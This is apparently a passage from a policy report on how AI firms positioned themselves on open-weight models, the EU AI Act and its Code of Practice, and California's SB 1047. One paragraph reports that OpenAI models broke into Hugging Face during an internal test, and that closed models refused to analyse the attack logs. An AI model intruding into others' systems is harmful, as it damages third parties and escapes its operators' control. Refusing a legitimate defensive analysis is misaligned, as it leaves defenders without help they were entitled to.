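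Press coverage made the dispute look simpler than the letters did. Axios (2024) named Meta and IBM as winners from the report and Google and OpenAI as losers, although Google had released open models itself. Fortune (2024) said that OpenAI advocated closing off models and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied for openness, but OpenAI had told NTIA that the best American AI industry would include both open and closed models.

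In the 2025 letters on the AI Action Plan, Meta and IBM again presented openness as an American advantage and opposed controls on weights, while Anthropic and Amazon stressed security. A company can care about security without wanting limits on open models, so the Anthropic and Amazon letters are weak evidence of opposition to open release. The worldview labels that Carvão and colleagues applied to the full docket don't settle who opposes open release, because a letter defending open models as a way to beat foreign rivals could count as either Open AI Innovator or National Security Hawk.

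### The July 2026 letter

The question came up again when a Chinese developer released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

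A coalition led by Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia responded with an open letter on 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported. AI News (2026) counted about two dozen signers that day, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. By 2 August there were 235 signers, including Amazon, according to *Open letters about AI development* by the software developer Willison (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

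Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signers argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is risky because nobody can recall released weights, and NTIA had wanted thresholds in place before harm occurred.

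The letter took no position on whether the law should require testing before release. In June, OpenAI had proposed mandatory government testing of the most capable models, and the letter it signed in July did not contradict that proposal. Counting all 235 signers as opponents of safety obligations for open models would therefore be wrong.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop hostile governments or criminals. He agreed with the signers that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but doubted that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might quickly help someone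 turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and admitted that the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective.

The same test would restrict open models more than closed ones. If testers find that a hosted model can help make a weapon, its developer can filter requests and close suspicious accounts. The developer of an open model has few such options and might have to keep the weights private. This difference follows from the risk, but it also means a uniform rule would favour companies that sell closed models.

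An incident that month gave each side some support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. Commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because of their security rules, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself. Open weights therefore helped a defender. The attack also showed that a model can do harm before anyone publishes its weights, and how dangerous such a model might be if others controlled it.

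### Has anyone changed sides, and does money explain it?

No company has clearly reversed its position. OpenAI may seem to have done so because newspapers had described it as favoring closed models, but its 2024 letter already supported both open and closed release. Microsoft's position changed more. In 2024 it accepted that certain dangerous abilities could justify licensing, and two years later it led a letter that does not mention licensing. Since a joint letter contains only what its signers can agree on, Microsoft may still hold its earlier view. Pielemeier and colleagues found that Microsoft's 2023 blueprint acknowledged an unresolved tension between security and openness.

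Axios attributed the companies' positions to how each one makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while a company that sells access to a closed model loses customers when a free one is nearly as good. The table compares this explanation with the record.

| Company | Commercial interest | 2024 position | Signed in July 2026 | Does the account fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells chips for any model | — | Yes | Yes |
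| Hugging Face | Hosts and shares open models | Risks mostly like those of other software | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Earns mainly from advertising, has released open models | Against restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Sells software and services to businesses | Protect open innovation | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Rents computing power, also sells its own models | — | Yes | Partly |
| Microsoft | Rents computing power, also sells closed models | Voluntary frameworks, possible licences for weapons-related abilities | Yes | Partly |
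| Google | Sells mostly closed models, also releases open ones | Assess benefits and risks | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Sells mostly closed models | Both kinds of release, with risk assessment of costly models | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Sells closed models | No letter in the Open Source Initiative's summary | No | Partly |

The account works for companies with one clear interest, but it explains little about Microsoft, Amazon and Google, whose cloud divisions gain from open models that compete with the companies' own models.

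OpenAI is the clearest exception, because cheaper open models threaten its profits. It may have signed because it believes in openness, or because it did not want to stand alone with Anthropic while the administration was deciding what to do. Signing also required little of OpenAI, since the letter did not oblige any company to publish a model.

The account only partly fits Anthropic. Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models, even though it would have removed some of the company's cheapest competitors from the American market. But he supported tighter controls on chip exports and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and both measures would slow the same competitors. He gave national security as his reason, and he would probably have written much the same post if he also had the company's revenue in mind.

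Meta came closest to stating its motives when it told NTIA that a developer's business model is a legitimate factor in deciding what to release. Its future releases may be better evidence of those motives than its letters. If Meta stopped publishing weights and still opposed restrictions on companies that did, its commercial interest in open models would no longer explain its position.

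## What did companies and associations tell the European Union?

The European Commission asked companies about AI rules in 2020, three years before NTIA did. Because the EU then passed a law, the European record shows what companies wanted at each stage, what the law required, and how they reacted. The Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020 and a draft law, the AI Act, in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024. A Code of Practice for general-purpose models followed in July 2025, and the EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026.

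### The 2020 questionnaire

The White Paper questionnaire asked respondents to rate statements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Six items concerned possible harms, such as dangers to safety, discrimination, and decisions that nobody can explain, and another six concerned mandatory requirements the Commission was considering, from the quality of training data to liability. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers to the first six to measure concern about AI, and to the second six to measure how strict a law the respondent wanted. They used regression models to estimate the scores of different kinds of organisation. They left out respondents who had skipped questions, which reduced the sample from 505 organisations to a little over 400.

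| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Trade unions, public authorities and others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted a laxer law, and the differences are too large to be chance. But the average business rated the requirements between "important" and "very important". Technology companies scored 4.06 on strictness and other businesses 4.22, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. The predicted strictness score for a business fell from 4.4 where the sector was weakest on the study's index to 4.1 where it was strongest.

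These scores are easy to overinterpret. Tallberg and colleagues describe the central conflict as one between innovation and protection, but the questionnaire did not require respondents to choose between them. Companies answered before the Commission had drafted any of the rules, and they could rate every requirement a 5 without giving anything up.

The average can also hide a strong objection. Suppose a company rates four requirements 5, human oversight 4 and liability rules 1. Its score is 25 ÷ 6, or 4.17, almost exactly the business average, although it firmly opposes one of the six. CCIA's European branch raised an objection of this kind, writing in its comments that strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless, would have "a chilling effect on innovation". The researchers repeated the analysis for each question separately, and business scored lower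 on every one, so the general result is sound, but it is little help in judging any one company's position.

The scores also don't show who respondents thought should check compliance, so two respondents could both give human oversight a 5 and disagree completely on that. PICUM, an organisation that defends undocumented migrants, wanted a trusted outsider to do the checking, while business respondents tended to want more self-regulation.

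Google argued in its 45-page response to the European Commission's AI White Paper that many existing laws were broad enough to apply to AI and that any new rules should fill specific gaps, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Google's *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, the company's own post about the filing, applauded the Commission's plans for investment and skills. The post alone made Google seem more supportive of the White Paper than it was. Google made much the same argument for relying on existing law to NTIA in 2023, which suggests a settled view.

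In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) grouped submissions to the same consultation by the beliefs they expressed and found that the groups cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. This fits the small gaps in the table, since types of respondent whose averages differ by half a point on a five-point scale must overlap a good deal. The thesis is a short student project, though, so it is weak evidence on its own.

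### What companies wanted changed in the 2021 draft

The Commission's draft banned a few uses of AI and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its use was on a list, such as sorting job applicants. Most duties fell on the "provider", the company that put the system on the market. Companies could now respond to particular clauses, and their letters became much more specific.

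Almost all the companies and associations objected to the definition of AI, which relied on a list of techniques that included ordinary statistics. IBM said that a GPS device also produces outputs that influence its surroundings. Bitkom (2021), the German digital industry's association, asked the Commission to delete "statistical approaches" and "inference and deductive engines" from the list. In *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), BusinessEurope, the main confederation of European employers, preferred an expert group's definition based on intelligent behaviour. AFME, which represents investment banks and other firms in wholesale finance, warned that a definition based on techniques would soon be out of date.

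Smaller firms also called the definition too broad, in European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission’s regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by national AI associations from Germany, France, Austria and four other countries. This is the widest agreement in the European record, but the letters are not all independent. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which made the same complaint, has Bitkom as a member association and Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook as corporate members.

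IBM (2021) proposed covering only software whose outputs its developer cannot fully predict. That would have excluded the GPS device, but also a simple points table that a bank uses to refuse loans. Such a table can be unfair even though its developer can predict every result.

Companies accepted the idea of a high-risk category but disputed which uses belonged in it. DIGITALEUROPE liked having a fixed list because companies could tell whether they were covered, but worried that an entry on critical infrastructure might include software for managing an office. IBM did not think that every use of AI in human resources should count as high-risk. Facebook considered the terms that defined high risk too broad, according to an article on the blog pinoydb (2021). In a joint letter that October, the Polish employers' association ZPP (2021) and its co-signers wanted the category to depend on measurable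 harm.

Several respondents objected to a requirement that training data be "free of errors". IBM called it impossible to comply with, and AFME called it probably unachievable. DIGITALEUROPE added that developers sometimes deliberately train a system on flawed data so that it can handle such data later. The objection was sound, because no large dataset is free of errors, and a rule that nobody can follow doesn't help a regulator identify careful developers.

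Outside audits caused less argument in the EU than in the American consultations, where they divided the companies. EU product law generally lets a manufacturer check its own product against technical standards, declare that it complies and attach the CE mark, which shows that the product meets EU rules. The draft applied this method to AI and required an outside assessment only in some cases. ZVEI (2021), the German electrical industry's association, supported the method in principle and pointed out that existing product laws already covered the safety of machines that contain AI.

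DIGITALEUROPE was more critical. It thought the paperwork was too heavy for small software firms and saw little point in a CE mark on software. It also argued that risks to fundamental rights are more subjective than physical risks, and that providers often can't assess them. That is a fair criticism of the draft, but it also undermines the case for self-assessment. If the provider can't judge whether a hiring tool discriminates, someone else has to, and DIGITALEUROPE did not ask for an outside assessor. It wanted the company using the system to take on more duties, and wanted that company and the provider to be free to divide them by contract.

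Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) gave the clearest example for moving duties to the user. In it, a restaurant uses a text-analysis service to find favourable customer reviews, which is harmless, and then to pick keywords out of job applications, which could be unfair to applicants. Microsoft, as the supplier, often can't see which of these its customer is doing. The company wanted the Act to recognise a separate "deployer" and to hold whoever is closest to the people affected accountable, though it agreed that suppliers should still test their systems and be open about them. The New Statesman reported that Google also asked for a class of deployers. The US Chamber later made the same role-based argument in Colorado.

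### Duties on the model or duties on the use

The 2021 draft of the AI Act based duties on a system's "intended purpose", which a general-purpose model doesn't really have. Boine and Rolnick described covering such models as "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole" in the subtitle of *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023). Between 2022 and 2023, the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each proposed ways to cover them. Most business letters on the subject were written in response to those proposals rather than a Commission consultation, so they come from whoever chose to write.

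Large suppliers wanted obligations under the Act to depend on how AI is used. In 2021, IBM asked for a clause stating that suppliers of software tools and pre-trained models are not providers under the Act. In September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, BSA (2022) led ten associations in urging the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act entirely. They predicted that including it would create "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and seriously damage open-source development in Europe. Around fifteen associations repeated the request a year later, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

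CCIA Europe (2023) proposed a compromise that July. Duties would apply to a general-purpose model only if someone deployed it in a high-risk area, and its maker would be exempt if the instructions excluded all such uses in good faith. A developer could easily have complied by writing that its model was not for hiring or lending, then sold it to an employer who ignored the instructions. Colorado's law later had the same gap.

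Firms that build products on other companies' models have the opposite interest. For example, a ten-person firm that sells a tool for screening job applications, run on a large developer's model, is the provider of a high-risk system. It has to show that the data behind the system are suitable, but it has never seen the data that trained the model. If the developer has no duties, the firm must negotiate for the information with a supplier thousands of times its size or do without it. For this reason, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small digital firms, argued during the 2023 negotiations that makers of the largest models should have duties of their own.

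The documents show this split, but large companies and their associations filed many of them and small firms filed few. The European AI Forum's 2021 statement shows that small firms sided with large ones on the definition of AI.

A company's position depended much more on whether it made models or bought them than on whether it was based in America or Europe, though many large buyers sided with the makers. In June 2023, executives of about 150 companies signed an open letter attacking the Parliament's version of the Act. Information Age's *EU AI Act met with claims of stifled innovation* reported that they wanted a regulatory body made up of technology experts. Dragoş Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the bill, replied that "the aggressive lobby of a few" was capturing other serious companies. The French developer Mistral, the strongest European maker of general-purpose models,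 also wanted the law to regulate uses. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for such models in place of binding rules.

Some associations also complained about procedure. *AI Act*, a joint statement by the internet companies' association DOT Europe with BSA, CCIA, ITI and others, objected that new copyright duties had been added late, without an impact assessment or a consultation on whether they were needed. The associations were right on that narrow point, because the Commission's 2020 questionnaire had not asked about general-purpose models.

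The final Act went against the large suppliers on the main question. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, and have a copyright policy. Makers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act left the details to a Code of Practice.

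### The consultation on the Code

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened a consultation on the Code on 30 July 2024, with responses due by 10 September. Ten trade associations, including BSA, CCIA, DOT Europe and AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Brussels, asked for at least two more weeks. They argued that they could not collect useful answers from members during the summer break (Kroet, 2024, *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation*).

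The AI Office extended the deadline by eight days, to 18 September. The new date appears in the questionnaire that Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights group, filed and then posted online. The extension presumably helped small organisations at least as much as the associations, which have permanent staff for this work. The request for more time is not evidence that the associations opposed the duties, or of any other view they held about them.

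The questionnaire also stated that the AI Office would publish only a summary, based on combined data, and would not quote anyone directly. Unlike readers of a US docket, anyone who wants the full letters must rely on organisations that publish their own, such as Homo Digitalis or ACT (2024), the app makers' association, whose comments on the first draft of the Code are dated 28 November 2024. Most of what developers told the AI Office during the drafting is not in any public file, although EU lobbying papers released under freedom-of-information rules fill a few of the gaps.

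### Who signed

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to every maker of a general-purpose model. Its safety and security chapter applies only to makers of the most capable models, who commit to writing a safety framework, assessing severe risks before release, using outside evaluators in many cases, and reporting serious incidents.

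Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies, while one that refuses must show this another way. The Code protects signatories less than a formal standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards, the technical standards that the EU formally recognises, give a company a legal presumption that it complies. The Commission has not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

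About two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that the rest was harmful to innovation and that the copyright rules were overreach. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

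| Company | Earlier position on the EU rules | Code in 2025 | Does the choice fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Rely on existing law (2020), recognise deployers (2021) | Signed, with complaints | Partly |
| Microsoft | Put duties closest to the use (2021) | Signed | Partly |
| IBM | Suppliers of pre-trained models are not providers (2021) | Signed | No, but the law had settled the point |
| OpenAI | Do not ban general-purpose systems (2021) | Signed | Yes |
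| Mistral | Regulate uses, not models (2023) | Signed | No, but the law had settled the point |
| Meta | Terms for high risk are too broad (2021) | Refused | Yes |
| Amazon | Only through associations | Signed | Cannot be tested |
| Anthropic | — | Signed | Fits its American letters |
| xAI | — | Signed the safety chapter only | Cannot be tested |

IBM and Mistral both argued against duties on models and then signed a code made up of them. By July 2025 the duties were law, and even a company that still thought them a mistake had good practical reasons to sign, since the Code set out what the regulator would accept. Signing is therefore little evidence of whether a company wanted the duties. It does show that the company thought it could work under them, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 BSA statement, in which ten associations called obligations for general-purpose AI virtually impossible.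 However, those associations were attacking a harsher proposal, which would have applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is stronger evidence of its position. Refusing gained it no exemption from the Act, and it could expect more questions from the AI Office. It must have objected seriously enough to accept that, or judged that the Code would burden it more than the Act itself. The refusal also fits its position in the United States, where it has been the developer most opposed to review before release.

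xAI's split choice shows why it matters which duties a researcher counts. A study of support for the Code would record xAI as a partial refusal. A study of safety obligations would record full acceptance, because the chapter that it signed contains the testing, the outside evaluation and the incident reports. Its objections were to disclosure and copyright.

Mistral's record is the most mixed. A week before the Commission published the Code, Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of more than 40 European companies in a letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Mistral then signed the Code within days of its publication. Either the letter or the signature alone would give the wrong idea of Mistral's position. The two are compatible if the company wanted a delay but was unwilling to accept uncertainty to get it.

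### Prohibited practices and high-risk systems

The bans in the Act caused the least disagreement. IBM supported the prohibited list in 2021 and noted that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition. DIGITALEUROPE supported bans on proven harms as long as the Act defined them clearly. At the end of 2024, shortly before the bans took effect, the AI Office consulted on them and on the definition of AI. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, analysed the answers to 88 questions in a report that the Commission published in May 2025, according to IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025). Industry sent almost half of the nearly 400 replies, and private citizens sent less than 6%.

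Respondents mostly wanted clearer terms and practical examples, and some still feared that the definition would cover conventional software. By then the Act had dropped the list of techniques and defined AI by its autonomy and by how it infers outputs from its inputs. The 2021 complaint persisted after the wording that caused it was removed, which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in AI itself, since no sharp line separates it from other software.

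The consultation on high-risk systems ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025. The form, preserved in AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025), asked respondents to name systems that should or should not count as high-risk and to say where they needed clarification. It did not ask whether they supported the rules. One question listed possible "safety components", from software that stops a machine after a fault to software that only predicts when a part will wear out, and asked which of them the Act's definition covered.

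A company can use such a form to seek a narrower law without opposing it. If enough manufacturers say that software which predicts wear is not a safety component, and the Commission adopts that view in its guidelines, the duties no longer apply to that software. To code these answers, a researcher would have to compare each example with the text of the Act and decide whether the respondent read it more narrowly or more broadly than is usual. That takes expert judgment and more detail than the AI Office's promised combined summary would give.

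The form also asked about an exemption that was not in the 2021 draft. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. This is close to what IBM and DIGITALEUROPE wanted. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so most tools that rank job applicants remain high-risk.

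### The Digital Omnibus

For much of 2025, business groups asked the European Union for more time to comply with the AI Act. In June, CCIA Europe called for a pause, and the letter that Mistral joined followed in July. In November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the Act to simplify it and delay parts of it. American and European businesses wanted much the same thing, but for partly different reasons. CCIA's members include developers of general-purpose models, and those developers' duties under the Act were about to start. Many of the European companies that signed the July letter make or use systems in the high-risk category.

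Industry had already asked for more time in 2021, when IBM wrote that the planned 24 months would be too short to train inspectors and prepare the technical standards. DIGITALEUROPE said much the same. The Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025 and then by August 2025, but they missed both dates. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation.

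IBM's forecast was therefore accurate, but industry had some control over the delay. As DIGITALEUROPE explained in its letter, industry and other interested groups write the standards inside the standards bodies. The draft Act would have let the Commission write its own "common specifications" as a fallback. DIGITALEUROPE opposed the fallback, and IBM wanted to allow it only after a standard had come out and proved inadequate. If the EU had followed IBM's advice, late standards would have left the Commission with little choice except delay. There is no sign that anyone planned this, but an argument for delay is weaker when it comes from groups that help write the standards and also oppose the alternative.

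The European Parliament approved the Omnibus in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The requirements for systems on the high-risk list now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Companies will have had 40 months to prepare for the first set and 48 for the second, counting from the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024.

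The Omnibus also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery, and the Commission can write the AI requirements into machinery law instead. For medical devices, toys, lifts and boats, the Commission can limit the Act where the product's own law already has similar requirements. But the Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material.

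The table compares the main requests from the letters with the law as it stands in December 2026.

| Request | Who made it | The law now |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the definition of AI | Nearly every business filing | List of techniques removed |
| Recognise a separate "deployer" | Google, Microsoft | Adopted |
| Exempt harmless uses in high-risk areas | IBM, DIGITALEUROPE | Adopted, except for profiling |
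| Drop the demand for error-free data | IBM, DIGITALEUROPE, AFME | Softened to "to the best extent possible" |
| Keep regulators away from source code | IBM | Refused, but access is a last resort, as DIGITALEUROPE had wanted |
| Allow more than two years | IBM, DIGITALEUROPE | Refused in 2024, granted in 2026 |
| Leave AI in products to product law | ZVEI | Adopted for machinery, possible in part elsewhere |
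| Put no duties on general-purpose models as such | IBM, BSA | Refused |

A match between a request and the law doesn't prove that the request caused the law's wording, since member states and academics made some of the same criticisms. Lake argues that requests framed as workable legal text survive drafting better than broad principles do. The table is consistent with that, because the successful requests were mostly small fixes to particular clauses, while the request that failed outright had the most money behind it.

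Businesses did not get everything they wanted from the Omnibus either. The requirements for high-risk systems are largely unchanged but will apply later. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates these systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they gave the EU more time without fixing the problem. Companies that consider the requirements unworkable have a reason to ask for further changes before December 2027.

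The rules for general-purpose models were not postponed in the same way. They have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Meta did not sign the Code but has the same duties as the companies that did.

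## What positions did they take on state frontier-safety bills?

Companies can rely less on general principles when responding to a state bill than when responding to a consultation. Since 2024, they have taken positions on three state frontier-model bills. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a weaker bill, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. SB 1047 divided developers more sharply than any federal request for comment had. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, Microsoft said it was neutral, and Anthropic eventually gave it cautious support.

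### How companies go on record

In California, a company puts its position on a bill in the subject line of its letter. It can support or oppose the bill outright, or choose "support if amended" or "oppose unless amended". Committees list these positions in their analyses, which have no column for neutral companies.

Most testimony adds little to the record. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) covers a July 2024 hearing where the chair allowed each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. Other speakers could give only their name, organisation and position.

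Letters to the governor are sent too late to appear in committee analyses, so readers depend on the senders to post them. OpenAI (2026) posted an August letter supporting SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots.

A registered position applies to one version of a bill. In March 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed SB 1047 "as amended March 20" (CalChamber, 2024). Six weeks later, a coalition used nearly the same words to oppose the bill "as amended April 30" in a letter posted by SIIA (2024), a software industry association.

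In its analysis of the bill that June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 21 organisations that opposed it outright or unless it was changed. Most were trade associations, including some for petrol stations and land title insurers. No frontier developer was listed on either side, although Meta wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, the same month. The committee's list therefore omits most of the developers' views.

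### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, a size no known model had reached. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause such harm. The bill would have banned release if the risk was unreasonable.

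Developers also had to hire an outside auditor, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent danger, the developer could face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence.

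### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024 under the heading "support if amended". It accepted that developers should publish a safety plan and be honest about it. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, and that its own safety policy had proved ambiguous the first time the company applied it to a product. It also thought the bill gave too much power to the Frontier Model Division, a new agency with no experience of building frontier models.

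Anthropic proposed deterrence through liability instead. If a developer's plan included tests for help with biological weapons but none for help with cyberattacks, the July version of the bill would have let the state sue over the gap. Under Anthropic's version, the developer could leave the gap as long as it described the plan truthfully and followed it. If criminals then used the model in a cyberattack that caused $600 million in damage, a court would consider the missing test when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care and should share the liability.

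Anthropic also asked for many smaller changes, including 15 days to report an incident, narrower whistleblower protections and the removal of criminal terms such as perjury. It wanted to delete the checks on cloud customers because they duplicated "existing federal requirements", a weak reason since the federal checks were still only a proposal. Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made every change it listed, and said it might or might not support it if they made only some.

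Legislators made some of the changes Anthropic had asked for. In the company's second letter, dated 21 August, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. According to the letter (Anthropic, 2024), the amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, narrowed pre-harm enforcement and tied liability to the quality of the safety plan. They kept the 72-hour deadline, the cloud checks and the broad whistleblower protections. The attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm, and Amodei worried that auditors would have to judge whether a company had taken "reasonable care" while the term was still vague.

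Amodei concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that Anthropic was "not certain of this". He never asked Newsom to sign it. A coder should record this as leaning towards support, with reservations.

In 2023, Anthropic told NTIA that the law should require outside testing and that a developer should halt deployment if a model crossed a danger threshold. In its July letter a year later, it resisted letting a state decide whether a safety plan was good enough. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic doubted California's expertise or thought the science was too young, and it gave both reasons. Amodei also wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Anthropic's federal framework of June 2026, which would let an agency act against unsafe releases, came within that period.

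### Opponents who named few clauses

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener written on the same day as Amodei's letter to Newsom. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the dangers concerned national security. He warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one backed the federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing and one paid for AI education, so none would have imposed a safety duty on developers.

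Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was nearly true. Kwon objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans, but he did not discuss whether the plans, the audits or the 72-hour deadline were reasonable. Coding the letter by obligation would show opposition to the bill but no position on almost every duty in it. Amodei agreed that federal rules would in theory be better, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

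Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, raised more specific objections in June. He told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill required and that it placed unrealistic obligations on companies that release open models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic raised a similar concern about testing, telling legislators that developers could not describe every test precisely before a training run that lasts for months. It therefore wanted looser wording, whereas Meta opposed the testing mandate altogether.

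Google's letter is known mainly from press coverage. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's warning that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". A Reuters story carried by ThePrint attributes a very similar warning to Meta. Both companies may have used the phrase, or one of the outlets may have mixed up the letters. The quotation does not show which clause Google objected to.

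Lovely (2024) reports in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Microsoft also sent legislators a long letter, but one of its lobbyists said the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law. A year earlier, Microsoft had called for highly capable models to require licences, a much stricter rule than anything in SB 1047. If it still held that view, it must have stayed neutral because SB 1047 was a state bill, or because of the bill's wording or the politics.

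Elon Musk, who owns xAI, was the only head of a large developer to call for the bill to pass. On 26 August he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should "probably pass" it, as Fortune (2024) reported. His post committed xAI to less than a signed letter would have, but it is consistent with the company's later choice to sign only the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

Anthropic was the developer most sympathetic to SB 1047, but it also criticised the most clauses. The Markup noted that Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the whistleblower protections, while Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote little about them in their letters. Anthropic's detailed objections were requests to a committee it hoped to persuade, whereas a company that wanted the whole bill to fail had less reason to suggest improvements. Counting objections would therefore misleadingly rank Anthropic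 as the bill's harshest critic among the developers.

### Liability for what other people do

In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, the business coalition wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Its first specific objection was about liability. It compared an AI developer to an engine maker held responsible for every dangerous car that someone might build around the engine.

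Anthropic wrote in July that courts would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its machines, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. Anthropic argued that an AI developer does have a duty to investigate the worst uses of its model and take reasonable steps against them, because it can train the model to refuse to help.

Anthropic's comparison is better for a model that the developer runs itself, because a hosted model, unlike a car engine, can refuse a dangerous request. The coalition also exaggerated when it wrote that developers would be "automatically liable", since it complained later on the same page that the bill's standard was "reasonable care".

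The coalition had a stronger argument about altered models. It pointed out that a third party could train a model on weapons data that the original developer had left out. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible unless the third party used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computing that brought a model under the bill. The committee's staff doubted that this rule was workable. They cited an estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. They also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens. By those figures, someone could change a model with a tiny fraction of the original training data and leave the original developer responsible for the result.

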